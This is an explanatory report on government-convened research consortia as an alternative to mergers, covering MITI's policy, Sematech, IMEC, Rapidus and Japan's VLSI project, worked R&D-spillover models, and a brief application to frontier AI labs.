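# Government-convened research consortia as an alternative to merging rival firms

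## What a government-convened research consortium is

A research consortium is an organisation in which competing firms fund and share defined research while remaining separately owned and competing in their products. Governments have convened consortia mostly in computing and chipmaking, usually because officials thought the country's firms were falling behind foreign rivals or were each paying for the same research. A government with either worry can leave the firms alone, bring them together for some of their research while they stay rivals in everything else, or press them to merge under one owner, which ends competition between them in both research and products.

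*Unintended consequences of industrial policy* (Shimamoto, 2021) describes how Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) went through these options in the early 1960s, when foreign machines accounted for 79% of the value of computers delivered in Japan. In October 1960 the ministry drafted a plan to consolidate the country's computer makers into a single state-sponsored company. The makers objected, above all to losing control of manufacturing and sales, and the plan collapsed. MITI then divided the plan by function. Seven makers jointly funded a company that bought their machines and rented them to users. Three of the seven (Fujitsu, Oki Electric and NEC) researched a large computer together from 1962, with a subsidy of up to 350 million yen. Production stayed with the individual firms. The joint computer never went on sale, but the three firms used the technology in their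 own products. From 1968, Japanese machines outsold foreign ones in Japan.

In aircraft, MITI got the single company it wanted. Six manufacturers worked as its subcontractors on terms that covered their costs plus a profit, so none had much reason to save money or find out what airlines needed. The company ran a deficit of 14.5 billion yen in fiscal 1970 alone. Shimamoto concludes that limited cooperation worked in computers because it left the firms' incentive to compete intact. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the computer makers also had protection from imports, priority orders from public bodies, and a commitment from IBM to delay production in Japan for two years.

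MITI existed from 1949 to 2001. Its strongest power was control over foreign currency, which until 1979 let it decide which firms could pay for imported technology. The Ministry of Finance controlled the budget, and its officials disliked giving money to several firms in one industry. When they raised this objection again in 1970, MITI sorted six computer makers into three pairs, and each pair set up a research cooperative. The subsidy came to about 57 billion yen between 1972 and 1976. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Three Groups of Japanese Manufacturers* gives that sum as the total for all three pairs, but Shimamoto gives it for each pair. The existence of a Japanese consortium is therefore weak evidence that officials thought pooled research was the best way to do the science, because sometimes it was the form in which they could get the money. By Shimamoto's account, limited cooperation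 was MITI's fourth preference, after a single national company, support for a few big firms, and groupings that included mergers.

### Four tests

According to a Government of Canada study, business writers had no formal definition of "research consortium" and used several. American Compass (2023), a US policy organisation, uses one close to the definition above, in which firms that normally compete work on a common technology platform, share the resulting intellectual property, and build different, competing products from it. This gives four tests for a consortium: separate ownership, a bounded research programme, shared results, and continued rivalry in products.

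A consortium differs from a merger in that its members remain separately owned. In their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000), the two US antitrust agencies, the FTC and the Department of Justice, wrote that most mergers end competition between the parties completely and permanently, while most collaborations preserve some competition and run for a limited time. The agencies would ordinarily treat a collaboration as a merger if it combined the members' activities in a way that ended all competition among them in some market, and if it had no end date within about ten years. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, but US courts still judge joint research by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition, instead of treating it as automatically illegal.

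The programme is limited to precompetitive research, which is research whose results rivals are willing to share because no member's product advantage depends on keeping them secret. Because this depends on what firms are willing to share, the topics that count as precompetitive vary by industry and over time. In Japanese chipmaking around 2000, universities did most of the basic research. A government-funded consortium called ASET took the next stage, and Selete, a company with eleven electronics firms as shareholders, did the development work that those firms still regarded as precompetitive. Each firm worked alone on anything closer to a product. The National Academies' *Current Japanese Partnerships* records managers of both bodies describing this division of labour at a US workshop.

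Members join a consortium for its shared results, but sharing also makes free riding possible. A spillover is the part of one firm's research that benefits other firms without payment. Free riding is using shared results while contributing less than one's share. Members can contribute money or seconded researchers, who are employees lent to the joint laboratory for a fixed period. The Japanese government financed ASET's projects, for example, but its funds did not cover the cost of the researchers, so the member companies supplied them at their own expense. A company can therefore free ride by lending its weaker engineers, even if it makes every payment it owes.

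It is hard to check whether the members of a consortium still compete on products, since firms whose engineers share a laboratory might also come to agree on prices. The consortium itself can at least stay out of the market. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that the charter of the US consortium Sematech barred it from making chips for sale.

### From exchanging information to merging

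Consortia sit in the middle of a range of arrangements. The further firms go along it, the harder it becomes to leave.

| Arrangement | What the firms do together | Who owns the results | Who can walk away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Compare data, agree on standards or forecasts | Each firm keeps its own; all may use the common document | Any firm, at any time |
| Consortium with a joint laboratory | Lend staff or money to one programme | The members or the consortium, under rules agreed at the start | Any member, on the terms it signed; it gives up later results |
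| Neutral institute | Pay for places in programmes that the institute runs | Usually the institute, which gives partners rights of use; partners may own some results | Any partner, when its contract ends |
| Jointly owned company | Hold shares in a firm that does research and may also manufacture | The company | A shareholder that can find a buyer for its shares |
| Merger | Everything | The single owner | Nobody, short of breaking up the firm |

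One organisation can use several of these at once. Sematech ran a laboratory and also an exchange in which each member supplied about 50 measures of its performance. Members got back an anonymous table in which each could recognise only its own figures. One member learned that it paid more for electricity than any other, and used the data to get a lower rate from its supplier.

ASET's 41 members were equal partners and admitted newcomers by a two-thirds vote. A research consortium also needs to agree on patent rules before it produces any patents. At first, ASET shared its patents with the government agency that commissioned the work, and passed its own share to the company that had made the invention. From October 2000 the contractor could claim the whole patent, which officials hoped would encourage more applications. ASET ran shared research centres, but some projects took place at a single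 member's site with that member's own staff. Majewski (2004), in *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?*, examined the contracts of US collaborations and found the same variety. Some outsourced the research, some divided it so that members worked separately, and some had members learn directly from each other.

Japan has had a legal form for such bodies since fiscal 1961, according to Shirai and Kodama's *Study on Member Enterprises in Joint Research and Development Projects*. MITI's successor, METI (2024), describes the present version as a corporation that companies, universities and public bodies set up with a minister's approval to solve research problems that none could solve alone. Its guidance also covers how an association may change its legal form, split, merge or dissolve, so a consortium can move along the range over time.

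A neutral institute employs the core staff, runs the equipment, decides who may see what, and signs a separate contract with each company, so the rivals never have to manage one another.

Firms that jointly own a company have to manage one another through its board. Cassiman (1998), in *The Organization of Research Corporations and Researcher Ability*, describes research companies in which the top managers of the member firms have joint authority over which projects to choose. Selete's budget of about $100 million came from its shareholders and two client firms, with no government money, but its engineers were on loan from the members, as ASET's were. Equal shares do not guarantee agreement. Hitachi, NEC and Fujitsu put equal amounts into a company called Japan Software in 1966, when MITI hoped for one operating system across all their computers, but they could not agree, according to the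 IPSJ Computer Museum's *Establishment of Japan Software (joint investment by NEC, Hitachi, and Fujitsu)*. A government that puts money into a company may want some control over it, such as a golden share, which lets a government veto major company decisions whatever its percentage of votes.

A merger puts one management in charge, so the firms no longer need to agree, but it also removes a rival that might have tried a different approach.

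### The five cases

- Japan's VLSI project ran from 1976 to 1980 and joined five computer makers: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. Its aim was the technology for "very large-scale integrated" chips, to keep up with IBM, and unlike earlier Japanese programmes it had an actual shared laboratory, as the blog Nintil points out.
- Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project ran from 1982 to 1992, with researchers on loan from eight electronics firms. MITI wanted a new kind of computer that would draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge, using many processors at once.
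- Sematech began in the United States in 1987 with fourteen chipmakers as members. Its aim was to restore American chip manufacturing against Japanese competition, with $500 million from the Department of Defense over five years and a matching sum from industry.
- IMEC is a research institute in Leuven, Belgium, which the Flemish regional government founded in 1984. Competing chipmakers and their suppliers pay to take part in its programmes on future chip technology.
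- Rapidus is a Japanese chipmaker that eight companies, among them Toyota, Sony and NTT, founded in 2022. It plans to mass-produce "2-nanometre" chips in 2027, according to Kwon (2026), in the Korean news report *日정부, 라피더스에 2029년까지 2.1조원 추가 출자 검토*.

The VLSI project, the Fifth Generation project and Sematech roughly meet the four tests. None of the rivals that use IMEC own it. Rapidus fits least well, because it plans to sell chips and most of its founders do not compete with one another in chipmaking. This report includes it to show what happens when a government backs one new manufacturer with many owners.

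### How chips get made

Four of the five cases concern chips, which are made on wafers, thin discs of silicon now usually 300 millimetres across. A factory builds hundreds of chips on a wafer at once, then cuts them apart. The production process is the sequence of steps that lays down thin layers of material, patterns them and etches parts away. An advanced chip takes many hundreds of these steps. In the patterning step, called lithography, a machine projects light from a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns, so chipmakers have spent decades and a great deal of money moving to them.

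A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre. Until the 1990s, a label such as "350-nanometre" roughly gave the size of the smallest features on the chip. Since then, the labels have become names for successive generations of process, each packing in more transistors than the last. Even the most tightly packed wires in a "2-nanometre" process sit about 20 nanometres apart, measured centre to centre, though news reports often wrongly explain the label as the width of the circuit lines. Two companies' "2-nanometre" processes may also differ.

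Chipmakers buy most of their machines from specialised suppliers that also sell to their rivals. A better lithography machine will reach every chipmaker that can pay for it, so a firm gives away little by working with rivals to improve it. Selete set common performance measures for new machines, tested the machines and sent processed wafers back to the suppliers. Sematech's members agreed on performance targets, and the consortium then contracted with suppliers to build equipment that met them.

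### From chips to AI

Does pooling research without merging produce shared progress, and would it do so for the frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models? Several of these labs aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people can do. Progress for these labs has to include safety, because they may race, speeding up development at the expense of safety for fear that a rival will reach AGI first.

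So far the labs have stayed near the loose end of the range. In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight and were now modelling the body on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. They hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

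A joint laboratory would be a much larger step, and the Japanese record gives some reason to doubt that it would work. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara compared firms' patenting before, during and after they took part in government-sponsored consortia. Results were better when the research was basic, and there was weak evidence that they were worse when members' products competed closely. Frontier AI labs compete very closely, so the success of a joint laboratory would depend heavily on whether they still have basic research they would be willing to share.

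## Why competing firms might share research and stay competitors

Rivals can gain from joint research in two ways, which economists call coordination and sharing. Flamm and Wang (2003) distinguish between them in *SEMATECH Revisited* because coordination and sharing affect spending differently.

When rivals can use a firm's research results for free, agreeing to share the cost can lead firms to spend more on research. Suppose a project costs 100 and is worth 80 to the firm that does it and 60 to a rival that gets the results for free. Neither firm will do it alone. If they agree beforehand to pay 50 each, both come out ahead and the project happens.

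Sharing research can save firms money even if none of their findings would leak to rivals. If fourteen firms would each run the same experiment, they can run it once and share the results. Each dollar they spend together then replaces fourteen spent separately, and each firm learns as much as before. A fall in research spending after a consortium forms can therefore be a sign that it is working. Irwin and Klenow (1996) interpret the Sematech data this way in *High-tech R&D subsidies*.

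Sharing research can also raise total spending, as Flamm and Wang point out. Suppose two firms must each spend 90 on preliminary work and 30 on product development to earn 100. Neither will invest alone, because each would spend 120 to earn 100. If they split the preliminary work, each spends 75 to earn 100, and industry spending rises from zero to 150.

Katz and Ordover (1990), in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, explain why licensing often fails as a way for firms to share research they have done separately. If a discovery costs 60 to make and is worth 100 to each of two firms, whatever the other does, a firm that waits to buy a licence may have to pay nearly the full 100, because by then it has little bargaining power. Each firm foresees this and does the research itself, so together they spend 120 on research that needed to be done only once. Secrets are even harder to sell, because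 a buyer wants to see the secret before paying and has no need to pay after seeing it. A consortium avoids both problems by making firms pay before the discovery is made.

### The d'Aspremont–Jacquemin model

The examples so far leave out the main reason rivals hesitate to share research: it may help a competitor and reduce a firm's own sales. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) includes this effect in a model simple enough to solve by hand.

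Two firms sell the same product at a price of a − Q, where Q is their total output. Both start with a unit cost of c. Firm i does an amount of research xᵢ, which cuts its own unit cost by xᵢ and its rival's by βxᵢ. Its unit cost is therefore

c − xᵢ − βxⱼ

The spillover β runs from 0, when a firm's research doesn't help its rival, to 1, when the rival benefits as much as the firm that paid for it. Research costs γx²/2, so each further cut in production cost is more expensive than the last. The firms first choose how much research to do, then choose how much to produce once they know each other's costs.

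The way to solve this is backwards. In the production stage each firm picks its most profitable output given what the other produces, which leads to

qᵢ = [(a − c) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ] / 3

Each firm earns qᵢ² before paying for its research. The rival's research lowers the firm's own cost but also makes the rival a tougher competitor. The term (2β − 1)xⱼ combines these two effects, and the benefit outweighs the harm only if β is above one half.

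Now go back to the research stage. A firm deciding alone adds research until the extra profit equals the extra cost:

(2/3)(2 − β)q = γx

Firms deciding together also count what each one's research does to the other's profit. This adds (2/3)(2β − 1)q to the left-hand side, which becomes

(2/3)(1 + β)q = γx

Since the firms are identical, each produces q = [(a − c) + (1 + β)x] / 3. Substituting this into the two conditions gives research per firm:

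- Separate decisions: x = (a − c)(2 − β) / [4.5γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]
- Joint decisions: x = (a − c)(1 + β) / [4.5γ − (1 + β)²]

Joint decisions produce more research exactly when 1 + β is greater than 2 − β, or when β is greater than one half. Below that, each firm's research mostly hurts the other, and an agreement lets both do less.

A merged firm chooses output jointly as well as research. Its research in each of its two laboratories is x = (a − c)(1 + β) / [4γ − (1 + β)²], and its total output is [(a − c) + (1 + β)x] / 2.

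The table works this out for a = 200, c = 100 and γ = 2.

| Spillover | Arrangement | Research per firm | Total output | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.8 | Separate research | 17.5 | 88 | 3,232 |
| β = 0.8 | Joint research, rival products | 31.3 | 104 | 3,472 |
| β = 0.8 | Merger | 37.8 | 84 | 4,202 |
| β = 0.2 | Separate research | 26.3 | 88 | 2,462 |
| β = 0.2 | Joint research, rival products | 15.9 | 79 | 2,646 |
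| β = 0.2 | Merger | 18.3 | 61 | 3,049 |

At the high spillover, the merged firm does the most research and has the lowest costs, yet it produces the least. It does more research because no competitor forces its price down, so it keeps more of the gains. The price is 116 under the merger, 112 with separate research and 96 with joint research. The sum of buyers' gains and profits is about 7,700 under the merger, 7,100 with separate research and 8,900 with joint research. Compared with separate research, the merger leaves buyers worse off, but the firms gain more than buyers lose.

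When the spillover (β) is low, buyers do best if the firms don't cooperate. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) contained a reversed inequality that made a merged firm appear to do more research than separate rivals in this case. The 1990 erratum corrected this. A merged firm does more research only if β is above about 0.41.

The profit column is the most worrying one for a government. The firms earn more from joint research at both spillover levels, including the one where it reduces research and raises prices. They earn even more from a merger. Rivals' desire to cooperate is therefore no evidence that the public will benefit. The government needs some idea of how far results leak, and the firms have little reason to be candid about it.

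### Free riding and full sharing

The firms also have to keep an agreement to do more research. At β = 0.8, each firm earns 1,736 if both do the agreed amount of research, 31.3. If one firm instead does 18.8, the most profitable amount for it, it earns 1,865 and its partner earns 1,484, less than the 1,616 the partner would have earned with no agreement. Each firm therefore has a reason to break the agreement and to worry that the other will, even though both would earn more by keeping it than by doing research separately.

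Kamien, Muller and Zang showed in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (1992) that pooling all the results makes this problem worse unless firms also agree on how much to spend. They compared four arrangements, which differ in whether firms share their results fully and whether they agree on spending. Firms do the least research when they share fully but each chooses its own spending, and the most when they share fully and agree on spending. Kamien and Zang added in *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (1993) that this last arrangement also brings the lowest prices and the highest profits.

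Under full sharing, a firm's research no longer gives it any advantage over its rival. The firm still gains a little because both firms' costs fall, but it would gain just as much if the rival paid for the research. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's formulas with β = 1 (full sharing), when each firm chooses its own contribution, research per firm is 14.3 and output is 86, slightly below the output of firms that don't deliberately share research. When the firms agree on their contributions, research per firm rises to 40 and output to 120.

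The figure of 120 is probably too optimistic. It assumes that two laboratories, each spending 1,600, together cut both firms' unit costs by 80. A single laboratory would have to spend 6,400 for the same cut. Dividing the research between two laboratories halves the total cost in this model because diminishing returns apply within each laboratory, but their results simply add up. That could be roughly right if the laboratories try different approaches, but not if they would have found the same things. In *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers*, Amir (2000) considers the model's validity questionable at large spillovers because of these increasing returns.

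Kamien, Muller and Zang avoid the problem by letting research spending spill over between firms instead of results. Under full sharing, the firms in effect pool their spending, and diminishing returns apply to the total. *Cooperation in the Classroom* (Goeree and Hinloopen, 2005) uses a version in which the cut in unit cost is the square root of the money spent. A lone laboratory then has the same costs as in the example above, so the two models are easy to compare.

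| With full sharing | Output if results add up (d'Aspremont–Jacquemin) | Output if money is pooled (Kamien–Muller–Zang) |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals, voluntary contributions | 86 | 75 |
| Rivals, agreed contributions | 120 | 86 |
| Merger | 100 | 67 |

In both columns, the two consortia rank in the same order and a well-funded consortium does better than a merger. But the consortium's benefits appear much smaller in the right-hand column. Its output of 86 is the same as two rivals would produce if each did its own research in perfect secrecy. The consortium reaches that output with half the research spending, which is a real saving but not a major technological advance.

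The merger's prospects depend even more on the choice of model. The earlier table assumed that the merged firm's laboratories share no more with each other than two rivals' laboratories do. That assumption is unfavorable to the merger, since a single owner can order its staff to share everything. If it does so and the laboratories' results add up, the merged firm produces 100 units, compared with 88 for separate rivals. A consortium would then match it only if at least 73% of each laboratory's results reached the other. If money is pooled instead, the merged firm produces 67 units, and separate rivals produce more at any level of spillover. Anyone arguing for a merger on research grounds therefore needs to show that the laboratories complement each other and that a consortium couldn't get them to share nearly as well.

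Goeree and Hinloopen tested the Kamien–Muller–Zang arrangements on economics students. Pairs of students chose how much to invest in cutting their costs and then how many imaginary widgets to sell, at a price of 40 minus the number the pair sold. With full sharing and no agreement, students tended to invest little, either because they hoped to benefit from their partner's investment or because their partner had done the same to them. When the pairs could make binding agreements, investment rose sharply. This is decent evidence that people understand the incentives, but weaker evidence about firms, because the teacher's assistant enforced the agreements by collecting the decision sheets, and no consortium can check its members' effort that easily.

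### What the models leave out

All of this assumes that firms that research together still compete in selling their products. Some of the students instead held back output to keep prices up, and typically produced much more once the teacher announced the last round. The same could happen in industry, even if managers never talk about prices. Katz and Ordover note that a consortium that charges members a royalty per unit sold raises everyone's cost of producing more. Sovinsky's *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* reports evidence consistent with collusion in real research ventures. If members collude completely, the results are those in the merger rows of the tables.

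The models also assume that every firm joins. But a firm may prefer to stay out and learn from whatever research leaks from the others. It will be most tempted to do so when spillovers are large, which is also when coordination would help most. Katz and Ordover concluded that many firms may not want to cooperate, even if the law allows it. They were writing just after the failure of U.S. Memories, a planned joint venture to make memory chips.

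This suggests that firms and governments want different things from a consortium. Firms will pay for results that outsiders can't get, at least for a while, but a government that wants to spread knowledge would like outsiders to have them too. The more the consortium shares with outsiders, the less reason firms have to join.

Kamien and Zang found circumstances in which prices are lower if an industry splits into several competing consortia, each with full sharing and agreed contributions. In those circumstances, two consortia are best. Even a government that has ruled out a merger therefore has some reason to hesitate before putting every firm in one consortium.

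Subsidies are another omission. When a government matches members' money dollar for dollar, each contribution buys twice as much joint research. Flamm and Wang note that this could push the spillover in a joint laboratory above 1, so that a dollar from one member is worth more than a dollar to each of the others. Members would find the consortium more attractive, but that isn't enough to decide whether the public should pay.

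Irwin and Klenow argued that a subsidy makes sense if a consortium exists for coordination, but not if it exists for sharing, because the money saved already gives firms enough reason to share. Flamm and Wang object that firms may do too little research even when no knowledge leaks to rivals, a point they take from Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Suppose an invention is worth 100 to one customer and 40 to another, and a perfect patent protects it. An inventor who must charge everyone the same price earns the most by charging 100 and selling to one customer. If the research costs 120, the inventor won't do it, although the invention is worth 140 to the two customers combined. To collect the full value, the inventor would have to charge each customer a different price, which usually isn't possible.

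Arrow's argument gives a reason to consider subsidies, but it doesn't establish how large they should be or whether a consortium should get them. Katz and Ordover are wary of subsidies because they do nothing to make firms share their results, and because firms can relabel ordinary work as research to collect them. They cite a study of the US research tax credit of 1981, after which the research that firms reported on their tax forms grew much faster than the research they reported in a business survey. Leahy and Neary, in *R&D spillovers and the case for industrial policy in an open economy*, show that when local firms cooperate on research and compete with foreign ones, the best policy may be to tax their research instead of subsidising it. This result depends on how the firms compete, but it is awkward for governments, which have mostly convened consortia to beat foreign rivals.

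Research may also be a race with one winner. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, a firm that does slightly less research has slightly higher costs, but a firm that comes second to a patent may get nothing. Katz and Ordover's model of a race depends on what a firm gains by winning and how its profit changes if a rival wins. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing costs a firm 40, and each percentage point a firm adds to its own chance of winning takes half a point off its rival's. Each point one firm gains then lowers its rival's expected profit by 0.9, of which 0.5 comes from the rival's lower chance of winning and 0.4 from the higher chance that the other firm wins. Firms that decide jointly will take this loss into account and slow their research.

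Weak patents can reverse this. If the loser can copy the winner, it might end up 60 better off. It might also learn enough from each point the other firm gains to raise its own chance by a tenth of a point. Each point gained by one firm is then worth 0.7 to the other, so joint decisions speed up the research. Much as in the earlier model, cooperation increases research when each firm's work helps its rivals on balance.

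Slowing a research race can be beneficial, because several firms chasing one prize can spend more than it is worth, and models of AI races add safety as another reason. Katz and Ordover don't think theory alone can settle which outcome is better, but they note that firms aiming to slow progress would want the broadest possible membership, since any firm left out could win the race. Industry-wide membership therefore doesn't show whether a consortium is a way to share knowledge widely or an agreement to slow research.

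Finally, the models put all of a firm's research either inside the agreement or outside it. Sematech's members agreed on common projects and kept others to themselves, guarding those against leaks. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* includes both kinds. In its model, the two reinforce each other, and joint work makes up between 20% and 80% of the total, with a larger share when spillovers are larger. That range is too wide to help much with budgeting, but the result fits the idea that firms should pool the research they can't keep to themselves anyway.

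In their erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin suggest that general, precompetitive research should leak more than the development of a particular product, because it is harder for one firm to capture the benefits. Results should also spread more easily between firms whose products are standardised. But standardised products bring fierce price competition. In the extreme case, which Katz and Ordover work out, two firms sell identical goods and always undercut each other, so any saving they share goes straight to their customers as a lower price. The firms earn nothing from the research, so they won't pay for it. To profit from what they share, rivals need some difference between their products or some research of their own.

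## Which research is shared: Japan's VLSI project

Firms that want to pool precompetitive research have to agree on which research counts as precompetitive. Five Japanese computer makers (Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba) argued about this for about a year when they set up the VLSI Technology Research Association. They founded it on 10 March 1976 for a term of four years. According to Okuyama's history of the chip industry, *半導体の歴史* (2011), the association's budget was about 70 billion yen, then worth $288 million, of which the government supplied 30 billion yen.

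The companies came together out of fear of IBM. In the spring of 1974 an anonymous dossier reached MITI, the state telephone company (now NTT) and the computer makers. It described a planned IBM "Future System" built around memory chips of one megabit (about a million bits) each. *超LSI国家プロジェクト*, a history by Tani, a former Mitsubishi Electric employee, traces the information to an American antitrust case in which IBM had to disclose its plans. Japanese makers had only just developed a 4,000-bit chip. Okuyama calculates that at three years per generation they would have reached one megabit in 1988. IBM was supposed to get there by 1980, but it never carried out the plan.

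The computer makers wanted the government to pay half the cost of developing a rival machine, which they put at about 300 billion yen. MITI officials would support only the chip technology and left the computers to competition. The two sides still had to settle how much of the chip research the firms would do together. The firms asked for a small joint laboratory that did only basic work, and for a target of 64,000 to 128,000 bits. MITI wanted a target of one or two million bits and a large joint laboratory, partly because the public would expect one in return for so much money.

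Tani judges that MITI mostly got its way. It did on the target, but the companies seem to have prevailed on the size of the joint laboratory.

### How much of the project was joint

The association had three laboratories. One had researchers on loan from all five companies and from the Electrotechnical Laboratory, MITI's electronics research institute. The other two belonged to groups of companies. The staff numbers come from Tani.

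| Laboratory | Who supplied the staff | Work | Staff in first year | Final staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory | All five companies and the Electrotechnical Laboratory | Basic technology | 54 | 100 |
| Computer Development Laboratories | Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric | Applied technology | 65 | 400 |
| NEC-Toshiba Information Systems | NEC, Toshiba | Applied technology | 186 | 370 |

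The joint laboratory therefore had about 11% of the staff. Yasuo Tarui, the engineer from the Electrotechnical Laboratory who directed it, puts its share of the association's budget at just over a tenth in his memoir (Tarui, 2020, *超ＬＳＩ共同研究所の思い出とその後の歩み*). Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, found from interviews and the association's records that the group laboratories' staff worked at sites scattered among the member companies and exchanged little information.

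Published figures for the government's share of the budget vary. *"Hybrid" Organizations* (National Academies Press) gives 60%, while *VLSI Revisited* (Sigurdson, 2004) says the companies matched the government's 30 billion yen. Tani reports that each company paid about 8 billion yen, which fits best with a government share of 30 billion out of 70 billion. The government provided its share as interest-free loans, which the companies had to repay if they profited from the technology.

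Since the joint laboratory cost less than 10 billion yen, at least 20 billion yen of the government's money must have gone to the company groups. The VLSI project was mostly subsidised company research, though its reputation comes largely from the joint laboratory.

### "Basic and common"

In October 1975 Tarui became chairman of the committee that had to choose the joint laboratory's research. The companies sent department managers, who were afraid of losing know-how to one another. Japanese chipmakers bought much of their equipment from the same American suppliers, so their secrets lay in how they modified the machines and ran the production process. The managers suggested that the laboratory buy expensive imported machines and that they meet occasionally to evaluate them. Tarui doubted that this counted as research. According to Okuyama, the managers hoped to try out machines their own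 companies couldn't afford and take the findings home. He adds that many of them minded losing to a Japanese rival more than losing to IBM.

Tarui's answer was to limit the joint laboratory to "basic and common" work. Companies worried about giving away their existing know-how, which basic research didn't require them to bring. They also worried about what they would get back, so the research had to be common, meaning that every company could expect to use the results.

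Tarui wanted the "basic" research to produce results within four years that would help to mass-produce chips in the 1980s, so it was not pure science. He left out truly original ideas because he thought they took five to ten years to prove. Instead, the laboratory would turn the companies' existing ideas into working technology for a generation of chips that nobody yet made.

He applied the rule to six fields:

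- The joint laboratory took all of fine patterning (drawing the circuits on the wafer) and all of silicon crystal.
- It took only the basic parts of processing, testing and devices, and left the rest to the groups.
- It left out chip design altogether, because design was closest to the product. People from the companies later thanked Tarui for this.

The companies' leaders were more relaxed about sharing know-how than their managers were. At the founding party in May 1976, the president of NEC told Tarui that the company would share its know-how. Tarui kept this to himself for ten years because he thought repeating it would embarrass both the managers and the president. An agreement between presidents evidently didn't settle what their engineers would share.

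Three of the joint laboratory's six research groups worked on fine patterning. Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba each supplied the head of one and most of its staff. Each group designed a different machine for drawing patterns with a beam of electrons, which can make finer lines than light, and built it with help from the head's own company. Hitachi's group used an electron source from the company's microscopes, Fujitsu's shaped the beam into rectangles, and Toshiba's swept a beam across a moving table. Each group had two years to build its first machine, so that it would have time to learn from the machine's faults and build a better one. Tarui also staffed all three groups with two researchers from each company that didn't lead one, so that those companies would hear about everything.

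This arrangement was a compromise. It preserved three approaches, which a single owner might not have done. It also let the three leading companies do much of the "joint" work on their own premises, with their own technology. Crystal research mixed staff from different organizations more thoroughly. A researcher from the Electrotechnical Laboratory led it, the companies contributed specialists, and no single company dominated.

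Sharing a building was not enough to get researchers from rival firms talking, so Masato Nebashi, the retired MITI official who managed the association, held drinking parties in his office, which was in an NEC building where alcohol was banned. Sakakibara thinks this contact mattered a great deal. He also points out that the companies continued to evaluate their own researchers, which made a posting to the joint laboratory less risky for a researcher's career.

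### Research through common suppliers

The work on silicon wafers is the clearest example of Tarui's rule. The chipmakers all bought their wafers from specialist silicon companies and had the same complaints. Heat during production caused defects in the crystal and could warp the wafer, throwing part of the circuit pattern out of focus. The chipmakers also wanted larger wafers, which hold more chips and make each chip cheaper.

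The joint laboratory's members pooled their requirements and ordered wafers from the silicon companies instead of making silicon in the laboratory. Researchers from the chipmakers examined the wafers together and reported their findings to the silicon companies, which could use them to make better wafers. The researchers traced the defects to carbon and oxygen in the crystal, and the warping to uneven oxygen content and to parts of the wafer expanding by different amounts as it heated up. The silicon companies learned what several customers needed at once, so they could make one kind of wafer that suited them all.

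As with lithography machines, the chipmakers gave up little by sharing this research, because the silicon companies sold to everyone. In the d'Aspremont–Jacquemin model's terms, the spillover was already high. A rival also couldn't learn much about a company's next chip from knowing that it wanted flatter wafers.

The same method worked for machines. About 50 outside companies helped build equipment. Among them, the camera makers Nikon and Canon worked on lithography machines, including the stepper, which exposes one small area of the wafer at a time. Kodama (1994), in *ハイテク技術経営論*, calls the chipmakers' contribution "demand articulation", meaning they turned a vague need into a specification a supplier could build to.

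Before the project, chipmakers who didn't want to reveal their plans gave suppliers vague instructions. A supplier that worked closely with one chipmaker ended up with a machine that contained too much of that customer's know-how to be sold to anyone else. One supplier quoted by Tani said the joint orders were easier to work with because the chipmakers finally stated what they wanted.

The suppliers, however, were not members. Sigurdson writes that firms like Nikon and Canon were only paid to deliver equipment and services, and that the association deliberately excluded them from its discussions and withheld its results. The members wanted to keep outsiders from making "unjustified gains". This was an odd policy for a project that depended on suppliers, and the suppliers still gained a great deal.

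### What came of it

The association applied for more than 1,000 patents. About half came from researchers at the joint laboratory, who made up a ninth of the staff. This is weak evidence that joint research was more productive, because the company groups worked on production processes, which a firm can often protect better by secrecy than by patents. By Sakakibara's figures, 16% of the applications were for inventions by researchers from different companies. Tarui considered this share significant, though the other 84% had no co-inventors from rival firms.

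The project's best claim to success is in equipment. Foreign suppliers' share of the Japanese market for chipmaking equipment fell from 70–80% in the project's first years to about 50% in 1980. One of the world's ten largest equipment makers was Japanese in 1980, and five were in 1990. The association was not responsible for all of these gains. One of the five was Advantest, formerly Takeda Riken, a maker of testing machines. Kodama writes that the association paid too little attention to testing and that Takeda Riken grew because of joint research with NTT.

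The project's electron-beam machines became useful for making the masks that optical machines need to print chips. Its planners had expected chipmakers to need electron beams for printing the chips themselves in the 1980s, because light would no longer print fine enough lines. But engineers kept improving the optical machines, and chipmakers went on using light. Tarui reports that a company descended from the Toshiba line now has 70 to 80% of the world market for machines that draw masks.

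By Sigurdson's figures, Japan's chipmakers at one time in the 1980s supplied about 90% of the world's 256-kilobit memory chips, and in 1989 they had 53% of the world chip market, against 37% for American firms. Japan's Cabinet Office, in *日本の産学官連携の成功事例（超LSI技術研究組合）*, credits the project with contributing to this lead. But the companies also had good quality control, and they could pay for new factories with profits from their other businesses. The market shares don't show how much of the lead came from the project rather than these other causes, let alone how much came from the joint laboratory rather than the company groups.

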